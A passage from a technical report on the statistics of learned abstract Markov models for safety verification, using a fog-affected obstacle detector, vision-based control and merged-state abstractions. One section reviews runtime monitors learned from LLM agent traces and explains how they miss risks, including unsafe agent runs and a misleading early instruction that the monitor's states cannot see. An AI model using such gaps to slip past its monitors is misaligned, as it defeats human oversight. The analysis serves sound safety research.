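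Biçer and colleagues contrast learning with planning from a known model. A planner who knows the concrete probabilities can choose the weights, for instance by letting the median point of each tile stand for the whole tile. A learner can't, because the exploring policy, the system and the shape of the tiles together determine the weights. Biçer and colleagues also show that a learner can't avoid the average by skipping the transition model. Q-learning estimates the long-term cost or reward of each action directly from experience, and when it treats tiles as states, its estimates converge to the optimal values of the MDP with transition probabilities $P^*$. *Q-Learning for MDPs with General Spaces* (2021) had already expressed this limit using the long-run distribution under the exploring policy. *Convergence of Finite Memory Q-Learning for POMDPs and Near Optimality* (2021) adds memory by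 using a window of recent observations and actions as the learner's state, and the limit still depends on the long-run distribution of the hidden state under the exploring policy.

Kara and Yüksel (2023), in *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments*, prove a more general version that requires only that averages over time converge, even if the recorded states are not Markovian. Their example is a machine that is either working or broken. A hidden fault breaks the machine at the next step, whether or not anyone is repairing it. When there is no fault, a repair always succeeds. At each step, a new fault appears with probability 0.1 if there was none, and an existing fault persists with probability 0.6. The learner records only whether the machine works, so "broken" merges two concrete states, one where a repair succeeds with probability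 1 and one where it succeeds with probability 0.

The exploring policy in their example repairs with probability 1/2 at every step. To see what other policies would give, let it repair with probability $q$. In the long run a fault is present 20% of the time. Let $u$ be the share of time in which the machine is broken with no fault present. The machine gets into this condition when a fault clears, which accounts for a share of $0.2\times0.4=0.08$. It remains in the condition if nobody repairs it and no new fault appears, so

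$$u=0.08+0.9(1-q)\,u,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad u=\frac{0.08}{0.1+0.9q}.$$

By the same reasoning, the machine is broken with a fault present for a share $v=0.12+0.1(1-q)u$ of the time. The learned probability that a repair succeeds is then

$$\frac{u}{u+v}=\frac{0.8}{1+q}.$$

This is 0.73 for $q=0.1$, 0.53 for $q=0.5$, and 0.42 for $q=0.9$. A policy that rarely tries to repair the machine leaves it broken long after the fault has gone, so its few attempts usually succeed, while one that tries immediately often does so when the fault is still there.

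Suppose someone learns this model from a cautious policy with $q=0.1$, obtains a tight interval around 0.73, and then deploys a controller that always repairs a broken machine. The controller's repairs succeed with probability 0.4. The interval was correct for the policy that produced the data, and ten times as much data from that policy would only have narrowed it around 0.73.

The other uncertain transition in this model doesn't depend on the policy. A working machine breaks with probability 0.1 whatever the value of $q$, because a machine that is working now cannot have had a fault one step ago. Unlike "broken", the state "working" therefore determines the probability of a fault by itself. One learned model can contain some transition probabilities that carry over to a new policy and others that don't, and the intervals around the two kinds look alike.

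Kara and Yüksel used Q-learning to choose a policy for this machine, with a cost for each repair and a higher cost for each step spent broken. It learned to repair whenever the machine was broken, at a simulated total discounted cost of about 1.66. When they also gave the learner the previous state, it learned to repair only after the machine had been broken for two steps in a row, which lowered the cost to about 1.59. The pair of states is still not Markovian, as they point out, but it carries more information about the fault.

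*Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2025) extends the result to learners that summarise their history in any recursively updated form, such as the internal state of a recurrent neural network, and that add a regularising term, commonly used to encourage exploration. The test system has four hidden states and two observations. States 0 and 3 produce observation 0, and states 1 and 2 produce observation 1. In 25 simulated runs of 100,000 steps, the learned values converged to the limit that the theory predicts, which depends on the exploring policy. With the paper's transition probabilities, the learned probability that action 1 leads from observation 1 to observation 0 approaches 0.26 under the exploring policy used in the paper, and 0.21 if that policy's preferences between the two actions are swapped.

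Observation 0 in the same system shows a more serious failure. Half of the runs start in state 3, but no other state leads there, so a run that leaves it never returns, and its weight tends to zero as the recording gets longer. The learned model then gives probability 0 of seeing observation 0 again after action 0, which is right for state 0, but the true probability from state 3 is 1. A safety analyst who learns a model from a few very long recordings can therefore miss conditions at the start of a run, even dangerous ones.

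In the analysis of Sinha and colleagues, the weights within an abstract state are the same for every action, because the exploring policy depends only on the learner's summary. Human drivers also respond to things the summary leaves out. Suppose that half of all approaches to an obstacle are on wet roads, and that the abstract state does not include the road surface. Hard braking fails to stop the car in time in 1% of cases on a dry road and 20% on a wet one. The drivers who produce the data brake hard on 90% of the dry approaches but only 10% of the wet ones. A tenth of the recorded hard braking is then on wet roads, so the learned failure probability approaches 0.029. A controller that always brakes hard fails with probability 0.105, which the learned model underestimates because the drivers braked hard mostly on dry roads.

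### Dependence between samples

The million-frame interval was valid because each frame came from a different run. Most data sets contain multiple frames from the same run. An analyst with a few hundred recordings will usually count every transition in them, and transitions from the same run can depend on one another.

Transitions sampled from the same state can be slightly dependent even when the chain is truly Markov, because a run's return to the state is evidence about where it went after the earlier visit. Strehl and Littman showed that the usual bounds for independent samples still hold for a true Markov chain, because every visit to a state draws the next state from the same distribution. This argument fails for merged states, since two visits to the same abstract state may begin in different concrete states.

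*An Analysis of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning from Abstracted Observations* (Starre, Loog and colleagues, 2023) showed that merging states can make samples dependent in a way that earlier guarantees did not cover. Starre's doctoral thesis, *Lost in abstraction* (2025), includes the paper as a chapter and works through a counterexample with four concrete states and one action. The abstract state $A$ contains states 1 and 2, $B$ contains only state 3, and $C$ contains only state 4. The run starts in state 1, which moves to $B$ with probability 0.6 and to $C$ with probability 0.4. From $B$ the run always returns to state 1. After a visit to $C$, the next exit from $A$ leads to $B$ with probability only 0.4.

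Consider the first two exits from $A$. The first leads to $B$ with probability 0.6. Without knowing the first outcome, the probability that the second leads to $B$ is

$$0.6\times0.6+0.4\times0.4=0.52.$$

If the two exits were independent, both would lead to $B$ with probability $0.6\times0.52=0.312$. But a first exit to $B$ sends the run back to state 1, so the second then leads to $B$ with probability 0.6, and the joint probability is $0.6\times0.6=0.36$. (The thesis prints the product as 0.321, a misprint that does not affect the argument.)

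The exits also have different distributions, since the first reaches $B$ with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.52. This can happen without merging. *Data-driven Abstractions for Verification of Deterministic Systems* (2022) points out that successive states along one sampled run generally come from different distributions, because the system's dynamics transform each state into the next. Starre shows that different distributions and dependence between samples are each harmless alone. The standard proofs fail when both occur together. He adds that work on learning from merged states regularly assumes independence, sometimes without saying so. An analyst with a simulator can still get independent samples by restarting it for each one.

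In the four-state example, the next exit leads to $B$ with probability 0.6 after an exit to $B$ and 0.4 after an exit to $C$. This weak correlation between successive exits raises the variance of the estimated frequency modestly, to 1.5 times what it would be with independent samples over a long run. With lasting fog, the correlation is much stronger.

### What the martingale bound guarantees

Starre and his co-authors replace the independence assumption with a weaker one that merged states satisfy. For the $i$-th visit to $s$, let $X_i$ be the concrete state behind it, and let $Z_i$ be the outcome (1 if the run moves to $s'$, and 0 otherwise) minus $p(X_i)$. The expected value of $Z_i$ is zero regardless of what happened earlier in the run and how that influenced $X_i$. The $Z_i$ therefore form a martingale difference sequence, and because they are bounded, the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality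 limits the probability that their sum is far from zero.

The full result concerns all successors at once. Let $|S|$ be the number of abstract states and $N$ the number of samples for one abstract state and action. The error is the sum, over all successors, of the absolute differences between the estimated probabilities and their target. The probability that this error exceeds $\varepsilon$ is at most

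$$2^{|S|}e^{-N\varepsilon^2/8},\qquad\text{compared with}\qquad (2^{|S|}-2)\,e^{-N\varepsilon^2/2}\ \text{ for independent samples.}$$

The martingale bound requires about four times as much data as the independent bound for the same guarantee. For a model with seven abstract states, an error of at most 0.01 and a 1% chance of failure, it requires about 757,000 visits to the state, compared with about 189,000 for the independent bound. With the same amount of data, its error margin is about twice as large.

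Much of this extra data requirement comes from the version of the inequality that the proof uses. A sharper version, which uses the width of the range in which each term must fall, restores the exponent to $-N\varepsilon^2/2$. The dependence therefore need not increase the amount of data needed, provided that the analyst accepts the same target.

The target is where the guarantee is weaker than it looks. It is not the long-run average $\bar p$ but

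$$\bar p_n=\sum_x\frac{n_x}{n}\,p(x),$$

the average with the weights that the data happened to have. These weights change with every new sample, and they depend on the policy and on chance. Starre says plainly that there is no fixed set of weights for the learner to estimate. For reinforcement learning this is good enough, because he then assumes that the merged states are similar, so that a model with any weights leads to reasonable decisions. The loss of value that remains belongs with approximate bisimulation. A safety analyst who cannot make that assumption has a bound on the distance to an average that would have been different if the data had been collected on another day.

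Suppose that the analyst has 100 recordings of 100 frames each, and that the camera records every frame, with or without a detection. Each recording takes place in a single kind of weather, which is fog with probability 0.1. That makes 10,000 frames, and an analyst who treats them as independent calculates a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.068\times0.932}{10{,}000}}\approx0.0025.$$

The true standard error is much larger, because the number of foggy recordings varies from one data set to the next. The miss rate of a single recording has two sources of variance. The weather contributes $0.9\times0.1\times0.48^2=0.0207$, and the randomness of individual frames adds $(0.9\times0.0196+0.1\times0.25)/100=0.0004$. The standard error of the average over 100 recordings is then

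$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0207+0.0004}{100}}\approx0.0145,$$

about 5.8 times as large. For estimating the long-run rate, the 10,000 frames are worth about 300 independent ones.

The martingale bound covers only the smaller of these two sources. The value of $\bar p_n$ is 0.0824 if 13 of the recordings are foggy and 0.0536 if seven are, and about a quarter of all data sets fall outside that range. In each data set, the estimate will typically lie within about 0.002 of its own $\bar p_n$, as the bound implies, but $\bar p_n$ itself has a standard deviation of 0.0144 around 0.068.

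Intervals that assume independence have coverage well below their nominal level here. The 95% Hoeffding interval for 10,000 frames has a half-width of 0.0136 and contains 0.068 in only about two thirds of such data sets. The narrower Clopper–Pearson interval contains it in about a quarter.

Lengthening each of the 100 recordings to 1,000 frames would only reduce the standard error from 0.0145 to 0.0144, whereas 10,000 recordings of one frame each would reduce it to 0.0025. An analyst with only the 100 recordings can still get a valid interval by treating each recording's miss rate as one observation between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality with $n=100$ then gives a half-width of 0.136, so the interval around an estimate of 0.068 runs from 0 to about 0.20. This interval covers the long-run average at its stated confidence, but it does not bound the miss probability in fog, which is 0.5.

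## Hidden variables that persist over time

An interval around the average miss probability is enough for a safety calculation if the weather changes with every frame. But when fog lasts, a second miss is more likely after a first, and the learned model can't represent this because its states leave out the weather. The collision probability calculated from the same interval is then about 2,000 times too low.

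### Partially observable models and belief states

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP whose state the observer cannot see directly. It has concrete states $x$, actions $a$ and transition probabilities $P(x,a,x')$, like any MDP, plus observations $o$ and the probability $Z(o\mid x')$ of seeing $o$ when the system reaches $x'$. A learned model with merged states fits this definition if the abstract state is treated as the observation. $Z(o\mid x')$ is then 1 if the abstraction function maps $x'$ to $o$, and 0 otherwise.

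An observer who knows all these probabilities can keep a belief state $b$, which gives the probability of each concrete state in light of everything seen so far. After action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule turns $b$ into

$$b'(x')=\frac{Z(o\mid x')\sum_x P(x,a,x')\,b(x)}{\sum_{y}Z(o\mid y)\sum_x P(x,a,y)\,b(x)}.$$

The belief $b$ has the Markov property even when the observations do not, because $b$ and the next action determine the probabilities of the next observation, and therefore of the next belief. Every POMDP is thus an MDP over beliefs. This MDP is difficult to work with because beliefs form a continuum even if there are only two concrete states.

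In the detector example, the belief is the probability $b$ that the run is foggy, and the next frame is a miss with probability $0.02+0.48\,b$. Each miss multiplies the odds of fog by $0.5/0.02=25$, and each detection multiplies them by $0.5/0.98\approx0.51$. If $b$ starts at 0.1, it rises to 0.735 after one miss, 0.986 after two and 0.999 after three.

An analyst who counts transitions between observations and then solves the result as if it were an MDP replaces the belief with aggregation weights that are the same after every history. For the detector, this is equivalent to resetting $b$ to 0.1 before every frame, no matter how many frames it has just missed. The estimate of 0.068 is correct only for a belief of 0.1.

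### How long a hidden variable keeps its value

Electronic noise in a camera takes a new value in each frame. Glare, rain and a driver's tiredness change over minutes, so their values in neighbouring frames are similar. A scratched lens, a worn brake pad or a faulty batch of sensors stays the same for a whole run.

A single parameter $r$ can vary the weather between these cases. Before each frame after the first, the weather is redrawn (with a 10% chance of fog) with probability $r$ and otherwise stays the same. With $r=1$ the weather is independent from frame to frame, and with $r=0$ it lasts for the whole run. For every $r$, 10% of frames are foggy and the detector misses 6.8% of them, so a data set with one frame from each run contains no information about $r$.

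The five-miss probability depends heavily on $r$. With $r=0.5$, a spell of fog lasts only 2.2 frames on average, but five misses in a row have probability 0.00031, more than 200 times the value for independent frames. With $r=0.1$, the average spell lasts 11 frames and the probability is 0.0022, already two thirds of the value for permanent fog. A disturbance can therefore invalidate a bound if it lasts about as long as the sequence of failures that leads to the accident, even if it ends long before the run does.

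### Five misses in a row, and at least one miss

With lasting fog, the probability of five misses in a row is 0.0031, as calculated earlier. The learned model gives $0.068^5$, or about 1.5 in a million, so the true value is about 2,000 times higher. Using the upper end of the interval from the million-frame data set raises the model's estimate only to 1.6 in a million.

For the event "at least one miss in five frames", the error has the opposite sign. The model gives $1-0.932^5\approx0.297$. The true probability is

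$$0.9\,(1-0.98^5)+0.1\,(1-0.5^5)\approx0.183,$$

because misses that cluster in a few foggy runs leave more of the other runs with no miss at all.

Let $g(p)$ be the probability of an event in a run whose miss probability is $p$ throughout. The true probability is the average of $g(p)$ over the hidden variable, while the learned model computes $g$ at the average $p$. The sign of the error changes because, by Jensen's inequality, the true probability is at least as large as the model's when $g$ is convex (curves upwards), as $p^5$ is, and at most as large when $g$ is concave, as $1-(1-p)^5$ is. For "at least two misses in five", $g$ is convex below $p=0.25$ and concave above it, so the inequality does not determine the sign when the two hidden values lie on opposite sides of 0.25. Direct calculation gives a true probability of 0.085 and a model probability of 0.040.

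*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), a paper on the reliability of AI agents, proves the same pair of inequalities for repeated attempts at a task. If the attempts share a hidden condition, such as the difficulty of the task, the chance that all $k$ succeed is at least the $k$-th power of the average success rate, and the chance that at least one succeeds is at most what it would be if the attempts were independent. For $k\ge2$, equality holds only when the success probability is the same under every hidden condition. The paper suggests testing for hidden variation by measuring the gap between the observed chance of $k$ successes and the chance predicted under independence. The same test for the detector would compare the share of runs with five misses to the fifth power of the single-frame miss rate, which requires recordings of whole runs.

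For safety cases, the underestimate is the dangerous error, and it particularly affects arguments from redundancy. A designer who takes five frames instead of one is counting on five separate chances to see the obstacle, but fog removes most of the benefit of all five at once. Without knowledge of persistence, the single-frame rate only supports the bound $P(\text{five misses})\le0.068$, because a run with five misses must include a miss in the first frame. A detector that sees the obstacle in either all frames of a run or none would reach this bound.

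### Memory as a repair

A learned model can recover some of the lost information if its states include part of the history. As an earlier section showed, a model with a separate miss probability for each count of misses (0.068, then 0.373, 0.493 and so on) gives the correct 0.0031. The count works because it determines the belief, so every run that reaches a count of two without a detection has the same probability of fog, 0.986.

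A simpler model conditions only on the last few outcomes. With a memory of one frame, it uses 0.068 as the probability of a miss in the first frame and a single probability of a miss after a miss in all later frames. With a memory of two frames, it adds a probability of a miss after two misses. The table gives the expected number of runs with five misses per million under each model, assuming the analyst estimates these probabilities from unlimited data.

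| Weather | No memory | Last outcome | Last two outcomes | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh in every frame ($r=1$) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Fog lasts 2.2 frames on average ($r=0.5$) | 1.5 | 161 | 299 | 309 |
| Fog lasts 11 frames on average ($r=0.1$) | 1.5 | 935 | 2,101 | 2,161 |
| Fog lasts the whole run ($r=0$) | 1.5 | 1,315 | 3,042 | 3,125 |

Two frames of memory bring the error down to about 3% in each case. But the error is still on the unsafe side, and an interval around the estimated probabilities doesn't cover it.

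Adding memory to the model increases its number of states. With $n$ abstract states, $m$ actions and a window of $k$ earlier steps, the model can have up to $n(nm)^k$ states. The valley-car model of Peper and colleagues has 1,008 tiles and three throttle settings, so remembering one earlier step could produce up to about three million states. The actual number would be smaller because the car can reach most tiles from only a few others.

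Adding the count to the state also leaves less data for each state, because the analyst has to divide the same recordings among more states. Suppose the analyst records all five frames of 10,000 runs and uses the model with a separate probability for each count. About 10,000 runs contribute to the estimate at count zero, 680 at count one, 254 at count two, 125 at count three and 63 at count four. If the analyst splits the 5% error allowance evenly over five Clopper–Pearson intervals, multiplying their upper ends gives a certified bound of about 0.007, more than twice the true value.

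Counting the collisions directly would have given a better bound. About 31 of the 10,000 runs have five misses, and the Clopper–Pearson upper limit for that proportion is 0.0044. A model whose memory reaches back to the start of the run has nothing left to extrapolate from. The Markov assumption allowed the analyst to make a claim about one run in a million from 10,000 frames. Without it, a 95% upper bound of one in a million requires about three million runs with no collision.

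A short memory is adequate when events before the window would hardly change the belief. *Convergence of Finite Memory Q-Learning for POMDPs and Near Optimality* relates the loss from a finite window to filter stability, the property that observers who start with different beliefs reach nearly the same belief after seeing the same observations. The detector has this property to a useful degree because a miss is strong evidence of fog. However, such results limit the loss in average reward or cost. An error of 0.001 is negligible in most rewards, but in a collision probability it can be hundreds of times larger than the quantity the analyst wants to certify.

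Sometimes no history window is long enough. In the four-state example of Allen and colleagues, the outcome of an action depends on which end state the agent last visited, and the agent can stay in the middle for any number of steps. One extra bit that records the last end state would make the model exact. The choice of what to record can therefore matter more than the length of the history. If the analyst can measure a persistent hidden variable, adding it to the state is often the best option. For example, a fog sensor on the vehicle would improve the detector model more than a long list of past outcomes.

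### Vision-based control with a new environment at every step

Peper and colleagues give the most complete published example of the method this report examines, applied to systems that steer by camera or by noisy position estimates. At each time step in their formal model, a sensor produces an image from the true state and the environment, a neural network estimates the state from the image, a controller chooses an action from the estimate, and known equations of motion give the next state. The environment is everything besides the true state that affects the image, such as lighting, and it takes a new random value from a fixed distribution at each step.

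They divide the true states and the estimates into bins. The valley car's controller receives the true speed but has to estimate the car's position from an image, and the estimation error falls into one of 11 bins, each 0.1 wide. They take 100 images with the car in each of the 1,008 tiles, count how often each error bin occurs in each tile, and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for each proportion. The resulting interval model of the perception system gives a range of probabilities for each possible error in every tile.

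Modeling the car's motion requires no data, but the model must allow for different positions within a tile. For each combination of tile and error bin, Peper and colleagues use the corners of the combined cell to compute the smallest and largest changes in position and speed. They add these changes to the lower and upper edges of the tile and allow a move to every tile that the resulting box touches. The model checker then looks for the worst case over the choice of next tile and the probabilities inside the intervals.

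In their first experiment, an agent starts at $(0,0)$ and has to come within 2 units of a waypoint at $(10,10)$ in fewer than 100 steps without hitting barriers at $x=12$ and $y=12$. Its estimate of the waypoint's position is noisy, but the noise decreases as it gets closer. With 576 tiles, each half a unit wide, and 200 estimates per tile, the model has about 16,000 transitions and takes two minutes to build. The certified probability of success at $\alpha=0.05$ is 0.691 from $(0,0)$ and reaches 0.843 from $(7.5,7.5)$, the best of ten starting points. The unperturbed system succeeded in every simulation run, with a 99% confidence interval that starts at 0.9947, so the certificate is valid but loose.

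Much of the looseness comes from the tiles. Peper and colleagues report that the model covered all the transitions they observed in real runs, but that only about a fifth of the transitions it allows out of a state are real. The certified success probability also changes abruptly with tile size, rising from 0.067 with tiles 0.8 wide to 0.695 at 0.75 and 0.9998 at 0.5. The main experiment also used tiles 0.5 wide but certified only 0.691, so the two calculations presumably differ in starting point or noise.

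The valley-car experiment adds random noise to the images. At the noise level treated as normal, the estimated position in one example image is off by 0.25, five times the width of a tile. The certified probability that the car reaches the top within 200 steps is 0.9991, both from position 0.2 at speed 0.07 and from position 0.3 at speed 0.06. These starts are favourable because the goal is at 0.45 and the car's maximum speed is 0.07, so each run could finish in a few steps. The figures don't cover the hard part of the task, which is building up momentum from the bottom of the valley.

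To validate a model in a new environment, Peper and colleagues compute a probability for each tile that the new error distribution lies inside the old intervals. They recommend summarising these probabilities with the median, since the minimum is often very low because some tiles have little new data. But their theorem about new environments requires the whole model to be valid. The median can't establish this, since nearly half of the tiles may have much lower values. Even the minimum overstates the probability that the whole model is valid. If all 576 tiles had an independent probability of 0.99, the probability that all of them conform would be $0.99^{576}\approx0.003$.

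The median separated normal from shifted environments in their tests. But they created the shifts by adding a constant offset of 2.45 to 3.0 to the position estimates, and the rate of successful runs was 0.505 at the smallest offset and 0.025 at the largest. They left out smaller offsets because they could not classify them conclusively. The experiment shows that the check detects shifts large enough to make about half of all runs fail, but not how it performs on shifts that would make one run in twenty fail.

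### Where lasting disturbances would enter

Peper and colleagues' theorem assumes that disturbances do not persist over time, so the points below are inferences from how the method works, not results from the paper.

The interval on the estimation error is the part of the method most vulnerable to hidden variables that persist. The model combines these intervals from step to step as if the errors were independent given the tile. A slightly misaligned camera, or low sun throughout a drive, produces similar errors at every step. Placing the system in each tile and taking 100 or 200 separate measurements makes the samples independent, as the Clopper–Pearson interval requires, but the samples then don't show how errors follow one another in a real run.

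Their own figures for offsets allow a rough calculation. Suppose one vehicle in ten has a constant offset of 3.0 in its estimates and the others have none. The fleet's success rate is then about

$$0.9\times1.0+0.1\times0.025\approx0.90,$$

so any certified success probability above 0.90 is false. The measurements in each tile would be the same as those from a fleet in which every vehicle has a one-in-ten chance of the offset at each step, and for those vehicles the next estimate usually corrects the last. A loose certificate such as 0.691 would still be valid in this example. The danger grows as finer tiles and more data make the bound tighter.

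The validation step compares error frequencies tile by tile and ignores the order of the errors, so it can't detect when errors last longer but their frequency in each tile stays the same.

The treatment of motion is much more robust. The position within a tile is also a hidden variable that persists, but the method allows every successor tile instead of averaging over positions. The resulting set of successors is valid however long the hidden position lasts, provided that the set is complete. Checking only the corners doesn't guarantee completeness, because the valley car's controller, a neural network that picks one of three throttle settings, could choose a setting in the middle of a cell that it chooses at none of the corners. The full coverage in simulated runs is good evidence, though not proof, that this rarely matters.

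### Other models of perception

According to Peper and colleagues, most formal work on camera-based systems describes perception with simple error probabilities or noise parameters, much like the single miss probability in the detector model. They also cite more detailed probabilistic models, including a 2023 case study by Păsăreanu and colleagues and *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) by Cleaveland and colleagues. They observe that nobody had examined these approaches under a change in the distribution of images. When a hidden variable persists over time, any such model that treats errors at successive steps as independent given the true state can underestimate the probability of a sequence of failures, for the same reason as the detector model.

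Perception contracts instead assume a hard limit on how far the estimate can be from the truth, and use it to prove that the whole system stays safe. Lasting errors don't invalidate the proof, because it already allows for the worst permitted error at every step. But the limit is hard to establish, and the obstacle detector has none, because it can miss the obstacle in any frame, even in clear weather.

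### Markov chains learned from language-model agents

Researchers have recently started to learn Markov models from recordings of AI agents, which are language models that carry out a task in many steps, calling tools and reading the results. An agent's next action depends on all the text in its context window, including its instructions, documents it has read and its own earlier reasoning. In principle, an agent with a limited context is a finite Markov process if the state includes the entire context and the agent's environment. But a context of 100,000 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 has $10^{500{,}000}$ possible values, so every practical model treats huge numbers of different contexts as the same state.

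The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent's state as its task state, memory and tool-call history, with labels for safety-relevant facts such as whether the user has logged in or personal data has leaked. The states in models learned from data include far less of this information.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) takes its states from the safety rule. For a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than a set time while the stove is on, a state records whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether the time limit has passed. ProbGuard counts transitions between these states in recorded runs and adds 1 to each count so that no permitted transition has probability zero. While the agent is running, it uses the resulting chain to estimate the probability that the agent will stay safe. If the estimate falls below a threshold,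 the system stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

Wang and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated household tasks with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Without the monitor, 40.6% of runs were unsafe and the agent completed 59.4% of tasks. When the monitor stopped the agent at a threshold of 0.9, those figures fell to 2.6% and 10.4%. When it gave warnings instead, 14.1% of runs were unsafe and the agent completed 47.7% of tasks. The researchers also applied the monitor to a driving simulator whose software uses no language model. At a threshold of 0.7, it warned of every violation in advance, in one case by 38.7 seconds, but it also raised an alarm in every safe run. At 0.3, it raised no false alarms.

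These results support using the monitor as an alarm much more strongly than they support the probabilities it estimates. At a threshold of 0.5, the monitor raised an alarm in 75% of the safe driving runs, which fits poorly with the paper's claim that its risk estimates are well calibrated. Wang and colleagues learned each chain from 30 runs. By their own analysis, estimating a probability to within 0.1 at 95% confidence takes between 185 and 1,016 runs in the driving tests and at least 530 for the household tasks. They acknowledge that the statistical guarantee does not cover an inadequate choice of states, and that missing history can bias the learned probabilities.

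Their kitchen example has such a gap, because the abstract state stays the same while the robot is away from a lit stove and the limit has not passed. The chain therefore gives the same risk after one minute away as after nine, although the rule is about elapsed time. For traffic rules with deadlines, Wang and colleagues solve this by adding a countdown to the state. The context window is harder to add. Their definition of an agent lets its choices depend on the whole interaction history, but the learned chain uses only the current facts. A misleading instruction read at the start of a task could affect every later step, much as fog affects every frame.

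*Measuring the Unmeasurable* builds its Markov chains by clustering recorded steps. A program turns each step into a list of features, such as the type of tool or an error code, and groups similar steps into states with labels such as "plan", "tool call" and "retry". Each state has its own probability of leading directly to success or failure, so in the chain a fifth retry after identical errors has the same prospects as the first. The paper acknowledges that the states merge memory, tool state and context, that no single choice of states is canonical, and that the chain is not meant to recover every hidden state.

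Unlike the other work, this paper tests the Markov property. One test compares the distribution of times to success in the chain with that in the data. The other uses the Akaike information criterion to check whether predicting the next state from the last two states fits enough better than predicting it from one to justify the additional parameters. On 15 artificial data sets whose next state depended on two earlier states, the first test found no problem in any, while the second rejected the Markov chain in all 15. Similarly, the detector's miss rate in individual frames looks correct, and only the relation between frames reveals the fog. If the chain fails either test, the paper recommends splitting the data, changing the features or using a richer model, and advises against drawing conclusions about reliability from the chain.

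Passing both tests is less informative, because the two-state comparison detects only one extra step of memory and would pass a model whose hidden variable is detectable only over a longer sequence. The paper's validation also uses only artificial data. On seven sets of traces, the learned chain predicted the probability of success within a given number of steps to within 0.053 on held-out runs. But the program that generated those traces was a Markov chain, so, as the paper acknowledges, the result doesn't show whether real agents are Markovian.

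Other projects focus more on finding the states automatically. *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) constructs states from execution logs instead of asking developers to define them, then learns an MDP from those states while the agent is running. *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?* (Koohestani, Li and colleagues, 2025) takes a theoretical approach and derives automata models for agents with limited memory. *ATLAS* (2026) uses a language model to choose the abstraction before learning a probabilistic automaton, which it proposes for monitoring, auditing and formal analysis.

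*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) builds its models only from which step directly follows which, and reports that they predict next steps and failures well enough to stop failing runs early. It also recommends them for safety auditing. This is a stronger claim, because a model that is right on average can predict typical next steps but still be wrong about the rare sequences that matter in an audit. The detector model estimated the average almost perfectly but was wrong by a factor of 2,000 on rare sequences.

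*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a setting that avoids part of the problem. A monitor sits between the agent and its tools and keeps a state that records only the facts about the environment that the safety policy depends on. When the agent requests a tool call, the monitor uses a fixed rule to compute the state that would result, and blocks the call if the policy forbids that state. The rule doesn't predict what the agent will do next, so it doesn't matter how much of the agent's context lies outside the state. The monitor can still fail if its state leaves out a relevant fact about the environment, such as whether a file the agent is about to send contains personal data.

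## Which ways of merging states give valid safety bounds

An analyst can merge concrete states that behave differently and still get a valid safety bound, provided that the abstract model allows for the worst of them. This makes the bound less precise, because it has to hold even for a run that is in the worst concrete state at every step. Most constructions of this kind come from formal verification, where the analyst usually knows the concrete transition probabilities and merges states only because there are too many to analyse. When the probabilities are known, there is no sampling error, so the gap between the bound and the truth comes entirely from the merging.

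### What an average can hide

Suppose an abstract state stands for 1,000 equally common concrete states. The vehicle stops safely in 999 of them and always collides in the other, where a brake line has burst. The average collision probability of 0.001 is correct for a random vehicle from the whole group, but a vehicle with a burst brake line collides with probability 1.

Merging can also remove paths or create new ones. *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample in which the largest probability of reaching a target state is 0.6. One way of merging the states and averaging their probabilities gives 0.5, and another gives 1.

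A system with four states produces these values. In state A, the first action always leads to state B, and the second reaches the target with probability 0.4 and otherwise ends in a dead end. In state B, the first action leaves the system there, and the second reaches the target with probability 0.6 and otherwise ends in the dead end. The best policy moves from A to B and then takes the second action, which reaches the target with probability 0.6.

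If the analyst merges A and B with equal weights, the second action reaches the target with probability 0.5 and the first action does nothing, so the controller can no longer move to the better position first. If the analyst merges the dead end with A and B as well, the second action reaches the target with probability $(0.4+0.6+0)/3=1/3$ and otherwise stays in the merged state. A controller that keeps trying this action reaches the target with probability 1, because the merged model contains a path from the dead end to the target that doesn't exist in the concrete model.

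The first merge understates the risk if the target is a collision and the actions represent whatever the surroundings might do. If the target is a safe stop, the second merge leads to certifying a system that fails in at least 40% of runs. Both merged models are ordinary MDPs, so a model checker would solve either without a warning.

### Averages, intervals and games

Schmidt and colleagues compare three ways of building an abstract model from a known MDP and a grouping of its states. Let $p(x,a,s')$ be the probability that concrete state $x$ moves to some member of abstract state $s'$ under action $a$.

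The first construction takes the plain average over the merged states:

$$\hat P(s,a,s')=\frac{1}{|s|}\sum_{x\in s}p(x,a,s').$$

A model learned from pooled counts is also an average, but its aggregation weights come from the data.

The second construction is an interval MDP whose intervals run from the smallest to the largest probability among the merged states:

$$\Big[\ \min_{x\in s}p(x,a,s'),\ \max_{x\in s}p(x,a,s')\ \Big].$$

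The third is a stochastic game, in which two players with opposite aims take turns and chance decides the outcomes of their moves. In each abstract state, an opponent picks one of the merged concrete states, the controller picks an action, and the next state is drawn using that concrete state's transition probabilities.

Suppose that two merged states move to a certain successor with probabilities 0.1 and 0 under some action. The average is 0.05, the interval is [0, 0.1], and the game lets the opponent choose between the two states.

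The definitions assume that all states in a group offer the same actions and that each group is wholly inside or outside the set of target states. An analyst can always meet both conditions by splitting groups.

Interval MDPs and games differ in the order of moves. In the interval MDP, the controller commits to one action for the whole abstract state before nature picks the probabilities. In the game, the controller moves after the opponent and so knows which kind of concrete state it is in. Suppose a vehicle has to steer around an obstacle, and the abstract state does not record which side is free. Steering towards the free side fails with probability 0.01, and towards the blocked side with probability 0.5. The interval MDP gives a worst-case failure probability of 0.5, while the game gives 0.01.

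Both bounds are correct, but the game's bound applies only to a controller that can see which side is free. Schmidt and colleagues assume such a controller, because they apply the game's policy to the original MDP by looking up the concrete state. If the controller can't observe the hidden variable, the analyst needs the interval bound or a game in which the controller moves first.

### Why the worst case covers every merged state

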